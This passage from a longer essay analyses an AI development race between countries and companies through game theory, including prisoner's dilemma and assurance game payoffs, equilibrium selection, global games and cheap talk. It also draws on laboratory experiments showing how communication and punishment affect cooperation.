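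Take the RAND game again, with g at 1.6, and suppose that the shared loss is 16 with one racer and 18 with two. (This is an illustrative calculation and not one of RAND's.)

| c₁ = 16, c₂ = 18 | Country 2: restraint | Country 2: racing |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: restraint | 6, 6 | −11.6, −8.4 |
| Country 1: racing | −8.4, −11.6 | −12, −12 |

If its rival races, a country now gets −11.6 by holding back and −12 by racing, so it holds back, even though it will then probably lose the race. If the second racer added only 1 to the shared loss, the country would get −11 by racing, so it would race. It would also race if the shared loss were 160 with one racer and 161 with two. Raising the total loss doesn't change the best reply to a racing rival unless it also changes how much the second racer adds.

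The intuition about losing everything is partly right here, because the expected loss from joining the race is the probability of catastrophe that joining adds, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe is a loss of 200, restraint is the better reply when a second racer would add more than 0.8 percentage points of risk. If the loss is 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.08 points. For someone who regards extinction as vastly worse than defeat, almost any added risk is a reason to stay out. But if joining would make a catastrophe slightly less likely, the same person has a strong reason to join.

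### Does a second racer make a catastrophe more likely?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a reason to think that the risk of losing everything does not make racing irrational. Its author assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent it from being built, so only the winner's AI matters. If later systems could still do damage, each would be another chance for something to go wrong. If two systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one would escape. But developers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes, in which case the second system would add less than 9 percentage points to the risk.

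A second racer can also add danger by making the first one hurry. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the whole increase comes from their racing harder. If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6 percent.

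Eighteen points is a lot of added risk, but the companies in Gan's model still race. A company that stopped would give up nearly all its chance of the prize, while in a catastrophe it would lose only its own business, because Gan counts no losses beyond the companies' stakes. A developer that also counted everyone else's lives might well decide differently. However, the 18 points depend on Gan's inputs. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that each company contributes a third of the hazard when they move at equal speeds.

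Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that one developer's pause could make things worse if others went ahead without strong protections. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the responsible developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In the terms used above, this is the saviour premium again, the claim that a careful second racer makes c₂ smaller than c₁. That claim can't be true of a developer that is no more careful than the rivals it hopes to restrain.

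A developer's example may also affect how careful the others are. Before this version of the policy, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. When it dropped that commitment, the research organisation GovAI worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If so, a careful company that keeps racing could increase the danger through its example, even if its research makes AI safer.

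Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not a roll of the dice with a set probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a reason to doubt that the risk cancels out exactly, but it doesn't settle how much any one developer can change the risk.

The best recent estimate suggests that a short, partial delay changes little. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two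 to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so a company that stopped altogether would presumably make more difference. The estimate also covers only the time gained, and nobody has worked out how much safer those days would make anyone.

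## What if informed rivals value winning and safety differently?

Rivals who agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still disagree about whether to risk one. Suppose A and B both accept that whoever builds superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would mean doom for everyone. A thinks doom would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good, while B thinks it would be only five times as bad. By the crossover formula in the LessWrong post, A prefers to stop when the risk is above about 5 percent, and B only when it is above about 17 percent, provided the other also stops.

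If winning is worth 10 to each and losing costs each 10, that post's model gives these payoffs, with A's first. (The numbers are illustrative and not the post's.)

| Risk of doom: 10 percent | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 0, 0 | −29, 4 |
| A: racing | −11, −14 | −20, −5 |

B has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and A has those of an assurance game, so if they know each other's values, both race. They end up worse off than if both had held back, though neither has misjudged anything. News about the danger would change B's mind only if it raised their shared estimate above 17 percent.

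### What leaders say about the risk

Amodei's and Musk's estimates of 10 percent or more are in this range. Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said only that it is "definitely non-zero". In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026) quotes that estimate in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and objects that such figures are not based on data.

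Estimates of AI risk may not refer to the same event. One person may mean extinction within ten years and another any permanent loss of human control, with no time limit. Public statements may also be milder than private ones. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

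Even a reliable risk estimate would not explain why the person who gave it is still racing. A leader who puts the risk at 10 percent and keeps going may think the prize is worth it, as B does. The leader may instead be like A, willing to stop but sure that others won't, or may believe that a catastrophe is less likely with a careful company in the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. A and B could both fear losing for that reason.

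### Why beliefs should converge and values need not

A theorem gives reason to expect well-informed rivals to agree about the danger. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. He proved that if their new estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

In his example, two people know nothing about how biased a coin is, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who gets tails puts it at one third. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knew how many tosses the other had made, one exchange might not be enough, but they could keep announcing revised estimates until they agreed.

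Mutual knowledge does not guarantee agreement. Aumann describes a case in which one person's estimate is a half, the other's is a third, and each knows the other's figure. They can go on disagreeing because the second person is not sure that the first knows the second's figure.

People who respect each other often disagree about probabilities even after long discussion. Aumann thought this might count against the assumption that they start from the same probabilities, but he also recognized that they might suspect each other of bias. He reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Developers whose fortunes depend on the danger being small seem especially prone to that.

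Even if A and B have no such failings and agree that the risk is 10 percent, the theorem would not bring their values together. A's estimate of the risk is useful evidence to B because A may have seen something B has not. A's horror of extinction is evidence about A, but it gives B no reason to feel the same. B could become convinced that extinction was morally 20 times as bad as winning was good and still care more about winning.

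Some apparent differences in values are really differences in belief. If one rival wants to win mainly because it expects the other to rule as a tyrant, evidence about the other's intentions could change how much it wants to win.

### The unilateralist's curse

With many rivals, joint restraint depends on the one most inclined to race. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that restraint can fail even when everyone has the same aim. In the paper's model, each of several people can take an action alone, such as publishing dangerous research, and will do so if it seems good for the world. Their estimates of its value contain random errors. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, one person has a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least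 one makes that mistake is about 50 percent.

The same thing happens when one person can spoil something that needs everybody's cooperation, as one racer can spoil joint restraint. Pooling information helps because the group can then act on its best joint estimate rather than its most extreme one. People can also correct for the curse without communicating if each asks, before acting, what to believe if all the others have judged the action harmful. In one version of the model, four people who reason this way act only if the action looks a full standard deviation better than harmless. A developer more confident in its safety methods than any of its rivals could treat their doubts as evidence.

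All of this assumes a common aim. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a note about people who act out of self-interest. Such a person may harm the common good by overestimating their personal gain, or may estimate it correctly and gain at everyone else's expense. Pooling information corrects only the overestimate.

Suppose, again for illustration, that five developers agree on the risk, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting the prize enough to race anyway. The chance that at least one races is 67 percent, and sharing more evidence about the danger won't lower that chance unless it raises their shared estimate of the risk.

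Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people accept a majority vote, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". This makes sense for someone who shares the group's aim and admits they could be wrong, but a developer that simply wants the prize more than the others do doesn't have that reason to comply.

### Fear of losing, and fear of dying

Rivals can also differ in how much they fear losing, which changes how much each must trust the other before holding back. With the payoffs above, A should hold back if it is more than 45 percent sure that B will. If A's penalty for losing is 20 instead of 10, it must be more than 55 percent sure. Advocates of racing mostly fear that an authoritarian state would gain lasting control of the world. That fear may influence governments more than companies, which could partly explain why President Trump rejected a slowdown.

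People can also be willing to accept a high risk because they will otherwise die of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would defeat ageing and raise that average to about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

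Waiting may be better still, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the delay that maximizes life expectancy, and the answer depends heavily on how long a person has left. The table applies it to a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. (The cases are illustrative and not Bostrom's.)

| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Best time to launch |
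|---|---|
| 20 | At once |
| 40 | After 8 months |
| 60 | After 4 years |

These people agree about the danger and how fast it is falling, and they all want to live as long as possible, but they want different launch dates. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable.

Someone who cares less about the distant future has less to gain from centuries of extra life. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year would cut the break-even risk in the first example from 97 to about 44 percent and lengthen the 8-month wait to more than two and a half years. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch.

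Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI but does not conclude that developers should race to deploy it. He wants them to be ready for a short pause before full deployment, when safety research may be most productive. His calculations leave out everyone not yet born. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said this approach may be one part of a more plausible view, but he would not argue that it is the correct moral stance.

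Counting future generations can change the answer a great deal. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if they made extinction less likely. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept larger risks. Binder worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction, because a technique that made a launch somewhat safer could lead a selfish actor to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

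Age alone does not predict what people want. The mathematician Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent.

The wish to live longer is a reason to want superintelligence soon, but not necessarily to build it first. A developer with this motive could let a rival win if it expected the rival to share its cures. The developer might still reject a long joint halt. If its rivals felt the same way, they would not face a collective action problem, because they would all prefer a joint race to joint restraint. Profit and glory, by contrast, go mainly to the people who take part in a successful launch, so they are reasons to be first even for someone who thinks the world would do just as well if a rival won.

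### How much is winning worth?

Rivals with the same values may also disagree about what the winner would get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, is less likely than advocates of racing assume. AI may improve through many small steps, none of which is decisive. If so, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a long lead.

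Long leads may be hard to get. Followers can learn from the leader's models, and advancing the frontier may become harder as returns to computing power and data diminish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, expect rivals to consider theft and attacks on data centers. They describe five security levels, of which only the highest protects against a determined and well-resourced state. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three.

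They use these arguments to revise the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. The payoffs to one country change as follows:

| | Racing alone | Joint restraint | Joint race | Restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a joint race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

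If we count only the risks, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Adding doubts about the prize makes racing alone no better than joint restraint, and adding the benefits of cooperation then turns the game into an assurance game. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the table shows what follows if the arguments are strong enough but doesn't measure their strength.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may even understate their case. They lower the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, because the winner may not dominate. They say elsewhere that losing would be much less terrible without a decisive advantage, yet they leave the payoff for holding back while the rival races at 0. If that payoff rose above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival.

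The best reply is that AI may soon speed up its own development. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, explains that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI starts to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply, the first company to reach that point could soon be effectively many years ahead. The gap between level 15 and level 30 might then open within months. A model stolen before the acceleration would quickly be out of date, unless the thief had enough computing power to start its own acceleration.

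Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that an uncontrolled AI gives no one a decisive advantage over others. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that safety research could keep up, but a weaker one to a developer that trusts its own methods.

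## If all prefer joint restraint, why might they still race?

In an assurance game, two countries both prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but each will race if it expects the other to. So even if they know each other's payoffs, each country's best choice depends on how sure it is that the other will hold back.

### How sure must each be?

The RAND model gives a simple answer. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate it themselves, but it follows from their payoffs. Racing gains a country g whatever its rival does, but brings on the shared loss, c, only if the rival is holding back. If the rival holds back with probability t, racing is better than restraint by g − tc. Restraint is the better choice when t is above

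t* = g/c.

This is the required trust. The table keeps g at 1.6 and still assumes that a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 20.

| Added chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Shared loss (c) | Required trust (t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 | 80 percent |
| 16 percent | 3.2 | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 8 | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 16 | 10 percent |

A worse catastrophe has the same effect as a more likely one. If the loss were 200 instead of 20, an 8 percent chance would be enough to make c equal 16.

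Learning that the danger is greater therefore makes restraint easier. A country that is 50 percent sure its rival will hold back races when c is 2 and holds back when c is 16. But g/c never falls to zero, however large c becomes, so both countries racing remains an equilibrium.

The need for trust disappears only if a second racer adds enough to the shared loss. If the second racer adds d, the required trust falls to (g − d)/(c − d), where g is the gain from racing and c is the loss with one racer. With g at 1.6 and c at 2, a d of 1 lowers the required trust from 80 percent to 60 percent. Once d equals g, restraint requires no trust.

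### The best equilibrium and the safest one

In a 1988 book, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two reasons for expecting one equilibrium rather than another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the alternative. It is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains that, with two players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate from it.

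In the RAND game, a country loses c − g by abandoning joint restraint and g by abandoning a joint race. Restraint is therefore the safer choice when c is more than 2g. The required trust is then below 50 percent, so a country with no idea what its rival will do would hold back.

With the numbers in the table, if racing adds between 8 and 16 percentage points of risk, joint restraint is better for both sides but racing is the safer choice for each. Above 16 points, restraint is both better and safer. Two governments that agreed that racing adds 10 points would both want joint restraint, but each would have a defensible reason not to try it.

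Van Damme and Carlsson give an example of how strong that reason can be. A bet pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but you need to be 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

Having more rivals makes this harder. In the earlier example of four rivals who are each 90 percent reliable, the chance that all of them hold back was 66 percent. If one racer is enough to cause the whole shared loss, and g is still 1.6, that chance is high enough to justify restraint when c is 16 but not when c is 2. To be 80 percent sure that all four will hold back, a developer would need each to be almost 95 percent reliable. These figures assume that the rivals decide independently, which may be too pessimistic. Rivals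 that watch one another and react to the same news might hold back together, though they might also race together.

### When confirmations are not enough

One way to build trust is to share evidence and confirm that the other side has received it. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that this can fail even after many confirmations.

His example also works with the RAND payoffs, though this version is an illustration and not Rubinstein's own. Two countries initially think c is probably 1, which makes racing the best choice whatever the other country does. Country 1 then discovers c is really 2. Its computer automatically sends the evidence to Country 2, whose computer automatically confirms receipt. Country 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

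If Country 2 hears nothing, it concludes that Country 1 has probably discovered nothing, and it races. Now suppose Country 1 has sent the evidence but received no confirmation. Either the evidence or the confirmation got lost. The evidence went first, so there is a slightly higher chance, 50.3 percent, that it was the one lost. In that case Country 2 races. Country 1 can therefore be at most 49.7 percent sure that Country 2 will hold back. It needs to be 80 percent sure to hold back itself, so it races too.

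If Country 2 receives the evidence but no reply to its confirmation, it is again slightly more likely than not that the confirmation never arrived. Country 1 would then be racing, so Country 2 races too. The same argument applies at every later step. The first 20 messages have an 82 percent chance of all getting through. Both countries then know the danger, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, but they still race. If the evidence had been common knowledge from the start, joint restraint would have been an equilibrium.

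This argument works only because the required trust is above one half. If c had turned out to be 16, a 49.7 percent chance that the last message arrived would have been more than enough to support restraint. The reasoning in *Electronic mail* is therefore most damaging when joint restraint is better but racing is safer.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the same result can arise in groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A series of meetings that each leave out some developers may therefore build less trust than one meeting that everyone attends.

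### Small doubts about the payoffs

Countries with nearly the same information may also fail to reach joint restraint because of what each thinks the other may have seen. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studied global games, in which chance picks the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player observes them with a small error.

Suppose each country makes its own good but imperfect estimate of g/c. A country whose estimate is above 1 believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. A country whose estimate is just below 1 would hold back if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But there is about a 50 percent chance that the rival's estimate is higher than its own, in which case the rival may well race, so this country races too. A country with a slightly lower estimate has to allow for that, so it also races. The same reasoning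 applies to lower and lower estimates until g/c reaches one half, where 50 percent confidence in the rival's restraint is enough to justify holding back.

Doubt can also lead countries to hold back. If restraint is the dominant choice for some possible payoffs, the same step-by-step reasoning extends it to higher values of g/c, until countries hold back whenever g/c is below one half. Only the risk-dominant equilibrium then remains, even if the errors are tiny.

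The RAND model has no such starting point for restraint, because g is always positive and a second racer adds no danger. In that model, doubt can therefore rule out joint restraint but not a joint race. Doubt could favour restraint only if the countries thought that joining a race might be a mistake even when the rival is racing.

The more developers there are, the greater the danger must be for them to hold back. In van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt, if one deserter is enough to spoil the hunt, each of n hunters goes after the stag only when a hare is worth less than 1/n of a share of the stag. Similarly, AI developers hold back only when c exceeds n times g. If g is 1.6, two developers hold back when c is above 3.2, but five do so only when c is above 8, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in the table above.

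That figure is less reliable than the one for two developers. Theories of equilibrium selection give the same answer for two-player stag hunts but usually give different answers for larger ones, and the answer from one theory that van Damme and Carlsson discuss doesn't depend on the number of players. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that a single outcome still survives with many players and actions, but it may depend on fine details of the errors.

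Joint restraint is easier to sustain when developers worry that a rival might have private reasons to race than when they worry about how everyone has read the same evidence. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting a tempting hare. Joint restraint can survive among these hunters as long as the chance that nobody else is tempted is higher than the required trust.

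### What is a promise worth?

The countries could simply promise each other to hold back. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that such a promise may tell the other side nothing. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reproduces the game he used:

| Aumann's game | Other player: safe | Other player: risky |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| Risky | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

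Both players would like to end up with 9 each, which requires both to take the risk. But a player who intends to play safe also wants the other to take the risk, because playing safe then yields 8 instead of 7. So a player has the same reason to promise to take the risk whether or not they plan to keep the promise.

The RAND payoffs have this feature as well. When c is 2, a country that plans to race gets 5.6 if its rival holds back and 4 if the rival races. A country that plans to hold back gets 6 if its rival does too and 2.4 if the rival races. Both kinds of country gain from a rival's restraint, so both would promise restraint themselves. In the original stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who plans to catch a hare gains nothing by sending someone else after the stag, and so has no reason to lie about his plan. Promises between AI developers are therefore less believable than promises between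 Rousseau's hunters.

Harsanyi and Selten had originally ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, but Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi, who in 1995 gave up payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance alone. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw the force of the argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. If a country expects its rival to believe its promise and hold back, the country does best by keeping its word, so a promise can work if both sides expect it to. Several experiments, including Charness's own, have found that promises often help.

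Farrell thought Aumann's objection was compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but less clearly so if the promise comes first. If he is right, a call for restraint would be least informative when the developer making it has already committed to its next large training run.

### How do people play these games?

Laboratory groups can fail badly to coordinate even when everyone has the same payoff table. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose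 1 earned 10 cents.

In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7. By the tenth, 72 percent chose 1, and no group had settled on an equilibrium better than the worst one. Pairs of students did much better.

Larger groups require more trust in each member, which helps to explain the difference. If the others choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 pays better on average than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all of them choose 7. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50 percent likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others acting independently has to be more than 95 percent likely to. AI safety would resemble this game if the least careful developer set the level of danger for everyone.

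Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested global game theory in an experiment with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They described it in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) and published it as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). They used Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's model of currency crises, in which traders profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell too. A crisis and calm can both be equilibria when the state of the economy is common knowledge, but there may be only one equilibrium when traders have just private estimates of it. Economists therefore worried that public information might make markets less predictable.

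The students played in groups of 15 and were told nothing about currencies. They chose repeatedly between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a gamble that paid a prize if enough others also gambled. The prize varied from 10 to 90 points, and a larger prize required fewer gamblers. In one version, a prize of 40 required 10 of the 15 to gamble. Everyone saw the exact prize in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private estimate that could be up to 10 points off. The gamble corresponds to restraint because it can pay more than the safe choice, but only if enough others join in.

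The table shows how large the prize had to be before gambling succeeded, in the version that required more gamblers.

| | Safe payment of 20 | Safe payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | 20 | 50 |
| Prediction for private estimates | 42 | 66 |
| Observed with private estimates | 44 | 55 |
| Observed with public information | 40 | 53 |

The theory predicted behaviour well when the safe payment was 20 and the estimates were private. When the safe payment was 50, students cooperated at much smaller prizes than it predicted. The theory was better at predicting the direction of changes. Students needed a larger prize to cooperate when the safe payment was higher or when more gamblers were needed, as risk dominance implies. Payoff dominance predicts the effect of the safe payment but not the effect of needing more gamblers.

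In 24 of the 26 stages with public information (two per session), where all the students saw the prize, one threshold cleanly separated success from failure. Public information therefore did not have the feared effect, though in theory the students could have settled on very different thresholds or failed to settle at all. It also lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points on average, so groups cooperated successfully a little more often.

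Heinemann and colleagues attribute much of the gap between theory and behaviour to limited reasoning. They cite earlier experiments in which people rarely went beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs, far fewer than the electronic mail game requires. Choices in the public sessions fitted a simpler rule, in which each student acted as if every other student had about a two-thirds chance of gambling. The researchers estimated that figure from the same results, so it still needs testing on new data.

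These groups were as large as van Huyck and colleagues' but cooperated far more successfully, probably because they could do without a few members. But none reached an equilibrium that needed more than 12 of the 15. In the RAND model, one racer causes the entire shared loss, which makes restraint as fragile as the choice of 7. In Gan's model of three AI companies, the risk falls noticeably when even one slows down, so the others' restraint would still be worth something if one company held out.

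## What do laboratory experiments show about communication and shared knowledge?

The students in those coordination experiments had to choose without talking to one another, but rival AI developers can talk. Many other experiments compare groups that may talk with groups that may not. The players usually know the exact payoffs from the start, so if they cooperate more after talking, the reason can't be that they learned more about the payoffs.

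Many informed people cooperate even without talking. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. Each does best by contributing nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, yet people who play only once typically put in 40 to 60 percent of their money. When people play repeatedly, contributions start well above the equilibrium and slowly fall toward it, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) noted in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. In assurance games, according to *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, people who cannot talk almost always fail to coordinate when the safe option pays well enough.

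### What talking adds

In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), David Sally pooled more than 100 experiments from 1958 to 1992. When people could talk face to face before a game they played only once, cooperation was more than 45 percentage points higher on average. In repeated games, talking before each round added about 40 points.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between experiments that measured cooperation differently. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can communicate cooperates more than about 84 percent of the people who can't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face talk and only 0.46 for written messages. Communication helped more in larger groups, and whether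 people talked before or during a repeated game made no significant difference.

The difference between speech and writing matters here because AI companies often address one another through blog posts and published policies. But a signed public promise may be more credible than a written message in an experiment, because breaking it would hurt the company's reputation.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested three explanations for why talk increases cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each player gains by breaking a promise. People may feel closer to someone they have talked to, they may not want to break a promise, or they may be able to tell whether the other person is the cooperative type. Talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points in the experiment, and the paper attributed about 41 of those points, or roughly 74 percent, to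 people recognising what type of partner they had.

If that is right, a meeting helps most when the participants don't yet know whom to trust. The heads of the leading AI companies have had years to form opinions of one another, and some once worked together, so they may learn little from another meeting. It could even confirm a suspicion, and a developer that would have held back might then race.

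Talk can help in assurance games too, even in Aumann's, where players have reason to promise to cooperate whether or not they intend to. When Charness tested that game, promises worked well if players made them before choosing what to do, and less well if they chose first, as Farrell had expected. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) compared assurance games and found that messages were less informative, and agreements more fragile, when players had a reason to misrepresent their plans, as developers with the RAND payoffs do.

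### Talk, punishment, and both together

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied whether people can keep agreements that nobody outside the group enforces. They compared talk alone, punishment alone, and talk followed by punishment. Ostrom described the games and their results in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999).

In each of 20 to 30 rounds, eight people each divided 10 or 25 tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared one, whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. They all had the payoff formula and a table of outcomes. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the shared investment. But one more token would then earn its owner almost 13 cents instead of 5, while costing the other seven people about 8 cents between them. In equilibrium, the group puts in 64 tokens and captures about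 40 percent of the possible gain.

The table shows the results for groups with 25 tokens per player.

| Condition | Percentage of the possible gain | After the costs of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or punishment | −3 | |
| Talk before every round | 62 | |
| Punishment alone | 39 | No improvement left |
| One conversation, then punishment | 85 | 69 |
| Groups that agreed on a plan and their own fines | 93 | 90 |
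| Groups that had this option but did not agree | 56 | |

Without talk or punishment, the groups did slightly worse than if they had left the shared investment alone. *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, by Schmitt, Swope and Walker, gives different averages for these experiments, 21 percent without talk and 73 percent with it. In both sets of figures, talk adds more than 50 percentage points.

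In the talk-only games, players saw the group's total investment after each round but not individual investments. They could tell when somebody had cheated, and they scolded the unknown cheat when they next met. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat return to the agreement.

Players with 25 tokens broke their agreements 13 percent of the time. Players with 10 tokens broke theirs only 5 percent of the time, and their groups earned close to 100 percent of the possible gain, compared with 37 percent when players could not talk. Players kept their promises less often when they had more to cheat with, which is a bad sign for agreements among AI developers, who keep adding computing power.

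In the punishment games, a player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from somebody else. Players punished often, though nobody would have paid to do so if they cared only about their own earnings. They mostly punished those who had invested too much in the shared market. But some players who were fined struck back at people they suspected of fining them, and the fees and fines used up everything the group had gained. A single conversation beforehand made punishment far more productive. States that used sanctions or sabotage against each other's AI projects without first agreeing on what counted as racing would be in a situation similar to the game with punishment but no conversation.

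The groups that chose their own fines did best, and their members broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the groups that failed to agree on a system of fines. However, there were only six groups, and the four that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Later work supports communication more consistently than punishment. In a 2010 experiment by Ostrom and others, players harvested an on-screen resource in real time. Talking improved results even after it had stopped, while costly fines did not. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), an account of the experiment, compares the resource to fisheries, forests and bandwidth. However, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a review of 187 effect sizes, found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, a difference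 that was not statistically significant. These figures measure cooperation, so they don't show whether groups were better off after paying for the punishment.

### When some rivals are not in the room

All the players in Ostrom's experiments took part in the conversations. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let only six of the eight players talk. In some sessions the other two were people in another room, and in others a random draw determined their investments.

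Outsiders made it harder for the six to reach and keep agreements. When the six cut back, human outsiders responded strategically. The six also cheated on one another more often, because they could blame the outsiders for a high total. Since they expected these problems, they found it harder to agree on a rule.

An agreement among American AI companies that left out Chinese ones could fail in the same ways. The Chinese companies could exploit it, and even if they didn't, a member that broke it might escape blame if nobody could tell whose work had sped up the race. Better monitoring would help identify violators, but it wouldn't stop outsiders from taking advantage.

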